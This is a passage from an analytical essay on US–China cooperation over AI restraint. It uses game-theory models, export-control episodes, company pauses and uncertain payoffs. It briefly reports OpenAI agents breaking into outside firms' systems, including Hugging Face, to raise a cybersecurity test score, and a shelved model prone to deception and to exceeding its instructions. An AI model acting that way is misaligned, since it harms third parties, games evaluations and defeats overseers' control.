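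In China, for example, agencies with different priorities shaped the rules for generative AI. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a strict draft that required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. The final version in July came from seven agencies, including those responsible for industry, science and economic planning. It asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research that had not produced a public service. The regulator mainly wanted to control information, while several of the other agencies were responsible for promoting the technology.

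The same division affects diplomacy. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese delegation at the two countries' AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, whereas the 2026 dialogue is part of a trade mechanism in which the commerce ministry has a leading role. Neither ministry commands the armed forces, which answer to the party's Central Military Commission, so an understanding about military AI depends on the commission.

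It can also be unclear how much the top leader knows. In February 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing. In June, President Biden said Xi Jinping had not known where the balloon was. If Biden was right, the United States had postponed the visit over something China's leader did not choose.

### The affiliates rule and the rare-earth controls

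A more serious episode began on September 29, 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its "affiliates rule". The bureau keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may not sell certain goods without a licence. The rule applied the same restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It took effect two weeks after American and Chinese negotiators had met in Madrid, during a trade truce that the two governments had reached in May and extended in August.

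On October 9 China's commerce ministry announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Under one provision, some foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The ministry would review applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses. Trump responded the next day by threatening an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

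Beijing treated the affiliates rule as a move by the United States, whichever office had written it. On October 12, a commerce ministry spokesperson listed it among the restrictions Washington had introduced since the Madrid talks and said it affected thousands of Chinese companies. American officials rejected the claim that these restrictions had prompted the Chinese controls. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described the controls as a bid for power over global supply chains. Their breadth suggests that the ministry had been preparing them for some time.

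The evidence that the American rule was a deliberate breach is weak. The joint statement from May dealt with tariffs and China's countermeasures against them, and it did not forbid new American export controls. The bureau said the rule was meant to stop listed companies from evading restrictions through subsidiaries. Bloomberg had also reported in May, months before the Madrid meeting, that officials were planning such a rule. The rule looks more like the work of an agency finishing a long-running project than a president's decision to cheat.

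However, Washington had reason to expect a reaction. China had already accused it that spring of undermining the truce, partly because the same bureau had warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips just after the two sides reached their agreement. It is unclear whether Trump or the negotiators considered the timing of the September rule.

Under grim trigger, a single violation ends cooperation permanently, even if it is unclear whether the country's leader authorised it. Suppose each country independently had a 10% chance per year of breaking an agreement through an agency's unauthorised action. The agreement would have an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of surviving each year and only about a 35% chance of lasting five years, even if both leaders always wanted to keep it. Under a more forgiving strategy, the agreement would last longer, but a government could also disguise deliberate cheating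 as a bureaucratic mistake.

In this case, Trump and Xi repaired the damage when they met in South Korea on October 30 and each side agreed to suspend its measures for a year. Both leaders could overrule their commerce departments once the dispute had become costly enough, which gives some support to treating each country as one player. But a secret AI training run could do lasting damage in about the time the leaders took to intervene.

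### When one player is a good enough approximation

Defenders of the models can reply that every useful theory leaves something out, and that arms control would be impossible to analyse if doing so required a full account of every ministry. Officials also need not agree about everything for a government to be treated as one player, because factions may want the same action for different reasons. An American general might support a limit on autonomous weapons because the weapons are unreliable, while a diplomat might support it because it would help relations with China. A model with one American player would still predict the decision correctly.

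Treating a government as one player is least reliable when a decision is close, because a small change in who holds power can reverse it. It also works poorly when an agency can break an agreement before the leadership notices. AI restraint could involve both problems, particularly if the gains from racing were large and the work was secret. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons might be easier to treat as a national decision, since leaders already keep close control over those weapons and have no obvious reason to give up that control.

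### Punishing a leader instead of a country

Leadership turnover can sometimes help sustain cooperation. McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, modelled countries that punish only the leader who cheated and resume cooperation as soon as that leader is gone. Citizens then have a reason to remove an offending leader, even if they approved of the cheating. Leaders who want to stay in office therefore have a reason not to cheat.

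Let V be the value that a leader places on each round in office. A leader who cheats gets T and V this round, then loses office and gets only R in each later round, because the successor restores cooperation. A leader who cooperates keeps getting R and V. Cooperation is at least as good when

(R + V)/(1 − δ) ≥ T + V + δR/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to **δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − R + V)**.

With T at 5, R at 3 and V at 10, the threshold is 2/12, or about 0.17, compared with 0.5 under the ordinary grim trigger. This lower threshold depends on citizens being willing to replace the leader. In the model, they do so if removing the leader reduces their payoff by no more than (R − P)δ/(1 − δ), which is 8 when δ is 0.8 and P is 1.

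McGillivray and Smith find that this advantage disappears unless both leaders are accountable. If either is too hard to remove, the threshold returns to the usual (T − R)/(T − P). Xi does not face competitive elections, and China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, so the lower threshold probably does not apply to the United States and China. Relations might still improve when an unaccountable leader leaves. The paper's example is Jordan, whose Gulf neighbours cut economic ties over its stance on Iraq after the Gulf War and offered support again when King Hussein died in 1999.

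American term limits cause a different problem. A president about to leave for good has no future years in office to lose, so V is effectively 0, the threshold rises to 1, and no discount factor below 1 is high enough. The president can cheat, leave on schedule and let the successor start with a clean record. To deter a departing president, China would have to threaten to punish the United States as a country, even under a successor who had done nothing wrong.

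The model also assumes that each leader is solely responsible for policy and that everyone in a country has the same preferences over international outcomes. It therefore accounts for leadership turnover but leaves out factions and agencies that act on their own. After the affiliates rule, a Chinese government trying to punish only the person responsible would first have had to decide whether that was the president, the commerce secretary or the officials who drafted the rule.

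## Whether governments control the companies that build AI

The officials who wrote the affiliates rule worked for the government that was accountable for it, but most of the people who build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time, work for companies. For the United States to hold back, its government would have to restrain OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others. The Chinese government would have to do the same with DeepSeek, Alibaba and their competitors. Each company has its own payoffs and knows more about its work than any official does.

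### A company's reasons to race

Suppose the two governments agree to cap the computation used in a training run. Let g be what a company would gain by secretly exceeding the cap, d the chance that inspectors catch it, and f the penalty if they do. A company that cares only about money complies when

d × f ≥ g.

If exceeding the cap is worth $10 billion to a company and inspectors would catch one violation in four, the penalty has to be at least $40 billion to deter it. The government sets the penalty and can spend money to raise the chance of detection, but it has to guess how much the company would gain. The company knows what it would gain, and it probably also has a better idea of the chance of detection, because it knows how well it has hidden the work.

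A government could be patient enough to meet the grim-trigger condition and still fail to prevent a race because its penalties on companies were too small. Its rival would find it hard to tell whether the government had failed to enforce the cap or had never meant to.

Companies also face a dilemma among themselves, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) pointed out, and the players in Fudenberg and Koh's model are firms. An article published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes a proposal for leading labs in several countries to pause together, subject to verification, because a lab that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

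Even companies that all want to slow down may need a government's help. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for the whole industry to develop AI more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he noted that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would require government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

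### Washington's powers

The US government can quickly restrict a company's AI models, as it did in June 2026. In April, Anthropic had announced that its model Claude Mythos could find previously unknown software flaws and said it would not release the model publicly. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to both models, and the company withdrew Fable from the public altogether. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users, according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

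The order governed who could use the models and left Anthropic free to train better ones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the government could already require American companies to slow frontier development with almost no preparation, but the administration has so far preferred not to. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized it as telling companies to press ahead and "police yourselves". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president said the same day that the administration would rather work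 with AI companies than regulate them.

Companies can also refuse government demands. In February 2026 Anthropic rejected a Pentagon demand that the military be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose, because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, which punished Anthropic but did not by itself give the Pentagon the terms it wanted.

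### Beijing's powers

China's government has more ways to intervene. Companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before they offer a chatbot to the public. In 2021 a state-backed fund took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board. In 2020 regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start.

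These powers work best on things that officials can see. The 2023 rules, for example, exempt unreleased research, so they would not apply to a secret training run. Officials may also ask for something their companies cannot deliver. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's for training after repeated technical failures. An American analyst who knew only which chips DeepSeek was using would have misjudged what Beijing wanted.

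### Smuggled chips and open weights

Some of the chips in China entered the country in violation of US law. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. On the same day, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the two chip models in the case, the H200, to approved customers in China.

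China never agreed to the American export controls, so this smuggling breaks no promise between the two governments. But it would still make a cap on computation hard to enforce, because neither government would know how many chips there were to inspect. A Chinese company might hide smuggled chips from Beijing too, since officials have been urging companies to buy Chinese ones.

Open-weight models create a different difficulty, because neither government can recall a model's weights after a company publishes them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and modify the model without the developer's knowledge. A decision to hold back would therefore have to come before the release. MacCarthy and Schonander write that almost all Chinese models are open because China wants them built into technology at home and abroad. The United States does not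 restrict open models either, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them. Publishing the weights does reduce the temptation payoff T, because the company gives up part of its lead.

### Restraint that companies chose

In late July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Critics called the statement naive about China and accused the industry of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves, as The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported. The request suggests that the signatories did not think their government had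 already made a move.

Two months later OpenAI shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the problem was safety. Jackson (2026) wrote in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to exceed its instructions, and argued that a private company should not be the one making such decisions. The cancellation kept the model from the public, but OpenAI retained what it had learned by building it. The company announced its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

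Anthropic's delay came earlier in development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on November 30 that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to other projects, including alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones.

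Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project modelled how long the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate is 2 to 3 days, about 5 to 7% of the six weeks, because research continues while pretraining waits. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this is slightly too low. In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect: it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress.

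### Whether China would see an American move

Some evidence suggests that China would hold Washington responsible for what American companies do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power, although DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, was based in London. Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean a credible promise not to threaten other countries' survival with powerful AI, but their point about attribution also applies to a slowdown.

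However, the AlphaGo evidence is about a company's achievement, and China may not give a company's pause the same weight. The Pentagon can buy what a company invents, and in 2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. If Anthropic paused, the other three would not have to. Beijing would therefore have good reason to blame the United States for any company that raced, but to treat one company's pause as a business decision and give the United States little credit for it.

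Another reason for doubt is that Anthropic, not the US government, bore the expense of the delay. Patell and Guest explain that an action can reveal a state's intentions if it is expensive, as when a government mobilises troops in a crisis. The delay is therefore evidence of Anthropic's priorities but very little evidence of Washington's. Amodei's essays would not reassure Beijing either, because in them he supports export controls and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic delayed partly to protect the model's weights better, which would also make them harder for China to steal.

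The delay is also difficult to observe because Anthropic kept selling its current products. A reader of StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how outsiders could tell the delay from a normal gap between training runs. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. That may satisfy Americans, but a Chinese intelligence analyst would want more evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

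*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power between research, customers and other uses, and that independent auditors check the figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that developers could game the measure. Either scheme would give a rival something to check, though Beijing would still have to trust the auditors. Beijing would have more reason to see the rules as an American commitment if the US government made them compulsory.

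### False alarms under a strict trigger

A company's act can set off a grim trigger, just as an agency's unauthorised act can. Suppose each country has five leading companies, and each company has a 1% chance per round of doing something that looks like cheating. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5% per country. The chance that neither country has an incident in a given round is then 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The chance of ten rounds in a row without an incident is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. On average, the first incident would come in about the tenth round.

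Sometimes an AI system does something that neither the government nor the company chose. In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of outside companies, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not asked them to attack these targets. If the agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory instead, Chinese officials might well have suspected an American operation.

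False alarms only slightly weaken the trigger's power to deter, but they make the agreement much less valuable. If s is the chance of a round without a false alarm, the threshold for δ becomes (T − R)/(s(T − P)). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it rises only from 0.5 to about 0.55. With δ at 0.9, unbroken restraint would be worth 30 to each country and permanent racing 10. Under grim trigger with false alarms, the agreement is worth 20.7, so almost half the gain from cooperation is lost.

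### Forgiving strategies and their price

The standard reply is to use a more forgiving strategy. After an incident, for example, both countries could race for k rounds and then hold back again. Let W be how much more this agreement is worth than permanent racing. A round of restraint adds R − P, after which restraint either continues or resumes when the punishment ends:

W = (R − P) + δsW + δᵏ⁺¹(1 − s)W.

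A government that cheats gains T − P at once and also returns to restraint after k rounds. Cheating does not pay if

**(1 − δᵏ⁺¹)W ≥ T − P.**

The table uses the same payoffs, a δ of 0.9 and a 5% chance of an incident per country. It assumes that both governments see every incident and that a false alarm does no harm in itself.

| Rounds of racing after an incident | Value of the agreement to each country | Highest T it can deter |
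|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4, if neither cheats | 4.5 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 24.7 | 7.9 |
| Forever | 20.7 | 11.7 |

With T at 5, punishment must last at least two rounds to deter cheating. If a lone racer stood to gain 9, it would have to last at least eight rounds, and the agreement would be worth 23.3. Countries can therefore forgive breaches that bring a small advantage, but forgiving a training run that might give one country a decisive lead is much riskier.

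Tit-for-tat has trouble with mistakes. If one country appears to cheat, the other retaliates, the first copies the retaliation, and the two can go on punishing each other in turn. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod found that tit-for-tat deals well with mistakes if the player is either generous, sometimes letting an offence go unpunished, or contrite, accepting the punishment for its own mistake without retaliating.

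Generosity weakens deterrence in proportion to how often a player forgives. If a player forgives with probability q, tit-for-tat deters a single act of cheating only when δ(1 − q)(R − S) is at least T − R. With the standard payoffs and δ at 0.9, a government could overlook about a quarter of offences before cheating became worthwhile. Contrition avoids this weakness, but both sides have to know whose mistake it was. The planned incident channel could help, since a government whose company has caused an accident might want to explain before its rival retaliates.

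Excusing what companies do also gives a government a reason to keep its distance from them, so that it can disown a breach of the cap. A rival could guard against this by judging whether the government stopped the company, disclosed what had happened and made the company give up what it had gained. If the breach was a training run, giving up the gain might mean deleting the model.

MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the problem through "parallel" steps, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons and tells the other about them. Neither country would threaten to end its restraint if the other cheated, so a company's misconduct could not set off a collapse. But without that threat, nothing deters cheating, so parallel restraint can last only where each country would choose the measure anyway, which is not the case in a prisoner's dilemma.

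### Whether governments will take closer control

Defenders of the two-player model can answer that the companies' independence is temporary. They expect governments to direct AI more closely as it becomes more important to national security, as they do nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest cite several forecasts of closer ties between Washington and the labs. The export order of June 2026 and the employees' request for government action both fit this view. The White House accord mentions possible future laws, and Amodei now wants legislation that would let the government block dangerous training runs.

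The evidence from September 2026 suggests otherwise. By then OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the administration responded with a voluntary pact. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks presented the pact as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Closer control, if it comes, may come after companies have made many of the decisions that an agreement was supposed to govern.

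More government control would reduce false alarms because fewer companies could act alone. A government that ran the labs also could not plausibly blame them for a violation. But it would still depend on what the engineers told it, because its officials would lack the knowledge to judge their work. A takeover could also damage the agreement it was meant to make possible. If Washington put the leading labs under military direction, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington was preparing to restrain them or to race.

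## Why the payoffs cannot be observed

To use the grim-trigger condition, an analyst needs values for T, R and P, but there is nowhere to look them up. A government's payoff from racing combines wealth, military power, prestige and the chance of a disaster, and no government publishes how it weighs them.

The order of the payoffs is unknown, as are their size and each government's beliefs about the other's payoffs. The order determines which game the two countries are playing. The size determines how patient a government must be, or how confident in its rival, to hold back. Each government acts on those beliefs, which can be wrong even if it is clear about its own payoffs. Jervis objected in 1988 that research on cooperation between states took their preferences as given, without asking how common prisoner's dilemmas are or how preferences form and change.

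### One rivalry, several games

Analysts have described the AI rivalry as at least three different games. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. In this model, repeated play makes the competition worse, as do the arrival of "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a first strike. Conditions for cooperation can appear once Root adds risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

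This result depends on whether sabotage is worthwhile, which analysts dispute. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) assume that sabotaging a rival's AI project is relatively easy, and conclude that the threat of it would deter either country from trying to dominate the other, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation does. A RAND analyst replies in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. Even if sabotage is easy, the countries might attack each other constantly, as in Root's first game, or never, depending on how much each would suffer from retaliation.

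*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against a race using assumptions that supporters of one often make. It assumes that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put survival first. A rival would then have reason to attack before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and the few people who did control it could overturn their country's democracy.

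Katzke and Futerman rank mutual restraint above winning the race. In their example, mutual restraint (R) is worth 10, racing while the other side holds back (T) is worth 2, mutual racing (P) is worth 1, and holding back while the other side races (S) is worth 0. (Their printed table swaps T and S, but their text requires this order.) They call this game a trust dilemma, which is a type of coordination game. It depends on T being lower than R, so a government that expected to win the race, control the result and avoid a war would reject the example.

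In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) compare the rivalry to a stag hunt, also called a coordination game. In Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong note that one country's use of an AI model does not stop another from using it, although the owner can refuse access. The stag represents the gains from trade and from working together to avoid dangerous mistakes. The comparison fits commercial AI reasonably well, but it does not fit military superiority, which two countries cannot both have over each other. Cooperation is therefore worth less to a government that places more value on superiority.

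Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, that developing AGI faster could make relations between the great powers more stable. A government that accepted this argument might rank mutual racing above mutual restraint, which would make the game Deadlock.

### How the size of the stakes changes the game

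When x is 0.3, the RAND model changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game once the shared cost c exceeds a fifth of the prize gap, A − B. If that gap is 100, the threshold is 20, so a government that estimates c at 5 is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that estimates it at 25 is in a coordination game.

A fairly small disagreement could produce these two figures. The cost c is an expected cost, so it depends on the damage from a catastrophe and its probability. With damage of 500, or five times the prize gap, c would be 5 if racing brought a 1% chance of catastrophe and 25 if it brought a 5% chance. A president cannot determine by experiment which figure is right.

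The prize is no easier to measure. Abraham and colleagues cite estimates that AI could be worth between $17.1 trillion and $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. These totals do not show how much more the first country would get than the second. If that gap were equally uncertain, the border could lie anywhere between 20 and 30, and a cost of 25 could fall on either side of it.

Roussel and colleagues show how several such uncertainties combine. In their model, each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control, both states get −C. Only a state that raced can lose control, and it does so with probability 1 − s, which the paper sets at 15%.

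Racing also improves a state's odds of winning. The improvement depends on B = (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. For two equally capable states, pausing is the better reply to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ 0.5W(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(1 − s) − 1,

and the better reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ 0.5sW(eᴮ − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to do what the other does, so the game is a coordination game. The table applies the formulas to four sets of assumptions. The paper plots the first three, and the fourth lowers the chance of losing control to 5%.

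| Assumptions | Racing is always better | Coordination game | Pausing is always better |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1, 15% risk | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, 15% risk | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 5% risk | C below 2.9 | C from 2.9 to 5.2 | C above 5.2 |

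If everyone agreed that losing control would be 2.5 times as bad as a safe win would be good, the first two rows would give a coordination game. A state would do best to pause in the third row and to race in the fourth, whatever its rival did. The paper bases its 15% on surveys of AI researchers but also notes that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. They also point to the safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries set up from 2023. This is weak evidence about C, because the polls measured public opinion,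 not leaders' views, and a government can open a safety institute without giving up any of its lead. None of it measures how China's leaders see the danger.

### What racing reveals

Economists often infer what people want from what they choose. In a game, however, a choice also depends on what the player expects the other to do. Let π be the chance, in a government's view, that its rival will hold back. In a single round, the government races if

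πT + (1 − π)P > πR + (1 − π)S.

An observer who sees a country race learns only that this inequality holds, and very different payoffs can satisfy it. The coordination game in the table uses the stag hunt payoffs from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*.

| Game | T | R | P | S | When does a government race? | What might stop the race? |
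|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Always | A believable threat of later punishment |
| Coordination game | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | When π is below 0.5 | Confidence that the rival will hold back |
| Deadlock | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Always | Only a change in the payoffs |

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in all three games. In the coordination game, two governments would race if both were pessimistic about the other's restraint, and from outside they would look just like two governments that preferred racing. Each further year of racing would make both more pessimistic, but an analyst still could not tell which game they were in.

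Official statements do not establish a government's payoffs either. In each of these games T is higher than P, so a government that intends to race still gains if its rival holds back. It therefore has a reason to praise restraint and say it would join in.

One country could test the other by pausing first. In the coordination game, a rival that believed the pause was real would pause too. In the prisoner's dilemma and in Deadlock, the rival would keep racing, so the test could not distinguish between those two games. A rival that kept racing might also have doubted that the pause was real. The country that ran the test would receive S while it waited for the result, which is a serious loss if S means falling behind for good.

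Decisions that look like restraint are just as ambiguous. President Trump, for example, decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China on the condition that the US government receive 25% of the sales. Critics charged that he was selling out national security, while Babic and Wong stress the leverage the United States gains when other countries depend on its technology. The decision might mean that Washington cares little about winning a race to AGI, that it expects to win by keeping China dependent, or that it wanted the money.

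### What each side believes about the other

A government can prefer mutual restraint and still race because it misjudges its rival. Suppose both countries put c at 25 in the RAND model, so each would hold back if it expected the other to. If each believes the other puts c at 5, each expects the other to race, so both race. RAND's model excludes this case by assuming shared perceptions.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which what the United States does depends on its belief about China. Suppose the US government believes there is a 10% chance that developing superintelligence would end in a loss of control. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence if the United States does not, and it considers that outcome just as bad. A government that puts survival first would develop it, because 10% is less than 20%. If it put the chance of Chinese development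 at 5%, it would hold back, even though its own preferences were the same.

The psychologist Scott Plous studied this kind of mistake during the Cold War. For *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985), he surveyed the United States Senate and a group standing in for the Soviet political elite, and reviewed both governments' public declarations. He concluded that the nuclear arms race was probably a "perceptual dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a perceptual dilemma, each side most prefers mutual disarmament but believes the other most prefers to arm alone.

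The American evidence is stronger than the Soviet evidence because the stand-ins did not make Soviet policy. Senators also risked little by telling a researcher that mutual disarmament would be best, and governments had good reason to say so in public. The survey shows that a perceptual dilemma was plausible, but it cannot prove that Soviet leaders would have given up an advantage.

In a follow-up experiment, *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1987) compared two ways of dealing with a rival: matching its moves from the start, and cooperating unconditionally for a period before matching them. The conciliatory opening increased cooperation more in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. A generous first step might therefore achieve a good deal if American and Chinese leaders merely misread each other, but very little if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

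Researchers do not seem to have run a comparable survey of American and Chinese decision-makers on AI racing, but some Chinese scholars describe the mutual suspicion. Xiao Qian, who works on international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that Washington increasingly treats Chinese AI as a challenge to its whole system, while many in China see American security arguments as a cover for containment. Xiao thinks both countries understand many of the risks, but each doubts that the other will act with restraint. That is close to a perceptual dilemma, although it is one scholar's judgment and not a measurement.

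Xiao also identifies a difference over trust. In Western security policy, rules and inspections are supposed to build trust gradually, while Chinese officials more often believe trust must exist before cooperation begins. Beijing could therefore reject an American proposal for inspections even if it preferred mutual restraint, and Washington might take the refusal as proof that China wanted to race. Xiao argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race already encourages policymakers to read defensive or precautionary steps as offensive.

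### Whether China is racing to AGI

Without direct surveys, analysts infer China's aims from speeches, investments and policy documents. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of an escalating race between the two countries "powerful, yet misleading". According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are rushing to build leading models but talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. Four American technology companies, by contrast, have together announced $650 billion in AI spending for the year.

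Chinese policy puts more weight on using AI throughout the economy. The national "AI+" plan aims to bring it into manufacturing, health care and finance. Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* reported that panellists broadly agreed China does not treat AI as a race centred on AGI. An article in American Affairs argues that Beijing still clearly wants to lead in AI but measures success differently.

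Other researchers think Beijing does want AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that the party-state considers AGI both attainable and necessary, and wants to pursue it alongside wider use of AI. Part of its evidence is a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, that AGI is a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Brookings instead counts Wu and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among a few exceptions to the national pattern.

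China may also be pursuing AGI by a route that American observers tend to overlook. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from Georgetown University's CSET, describes a state-backed project to develop AI that learns by interacting with its surroundings. In 2021 the project's founders, including Huawei and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presented their plans as a basis for "autonomously controllable AGI". ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* also finds Chinese work on self-improving machines, based on a different theory of how intelligence works. An analyst who counted only very large training runs would miss much of this effort.

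ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* set out both positions as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and gave the Skeptic the stronger case, especially on government policy. That seems a fair reading of the public evidence, but much of that evidence is from 2025, and leaders may have changed their minds as AI improved. A lack of large Chinese training runs would not prove a lack of interest either, because American export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy.

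A country that mainly wants to use AI loses less by coming second, which changes its payoffs. Suppose Washington sees a prize gap of 100 and Beijing sees one of only 40. With x at 0.3, RAND's border between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game is 20 for the United States and 8 for China. If both put c at 10, the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma and China is in a coordination game. In a single round, the United States then races whatever China does, and China gains 8 by racing too. Washington would take China's racing as confirmation of its fears, although China would have held back if the United States had.

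American aims are not entirely clear either. The Wire China notes that the Trump administration has seemed more sceptical about AGI than some officials in earlier administrations, and more interested in keeping American technology dominant worldwide. Yet the administration still describes AI as a contest that one side must win. A government that wanted market share might be more willing to accept a cap on the most dangerous systems than one that expected AGI to decide the balance of power.

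### When the order of payoffs is enough

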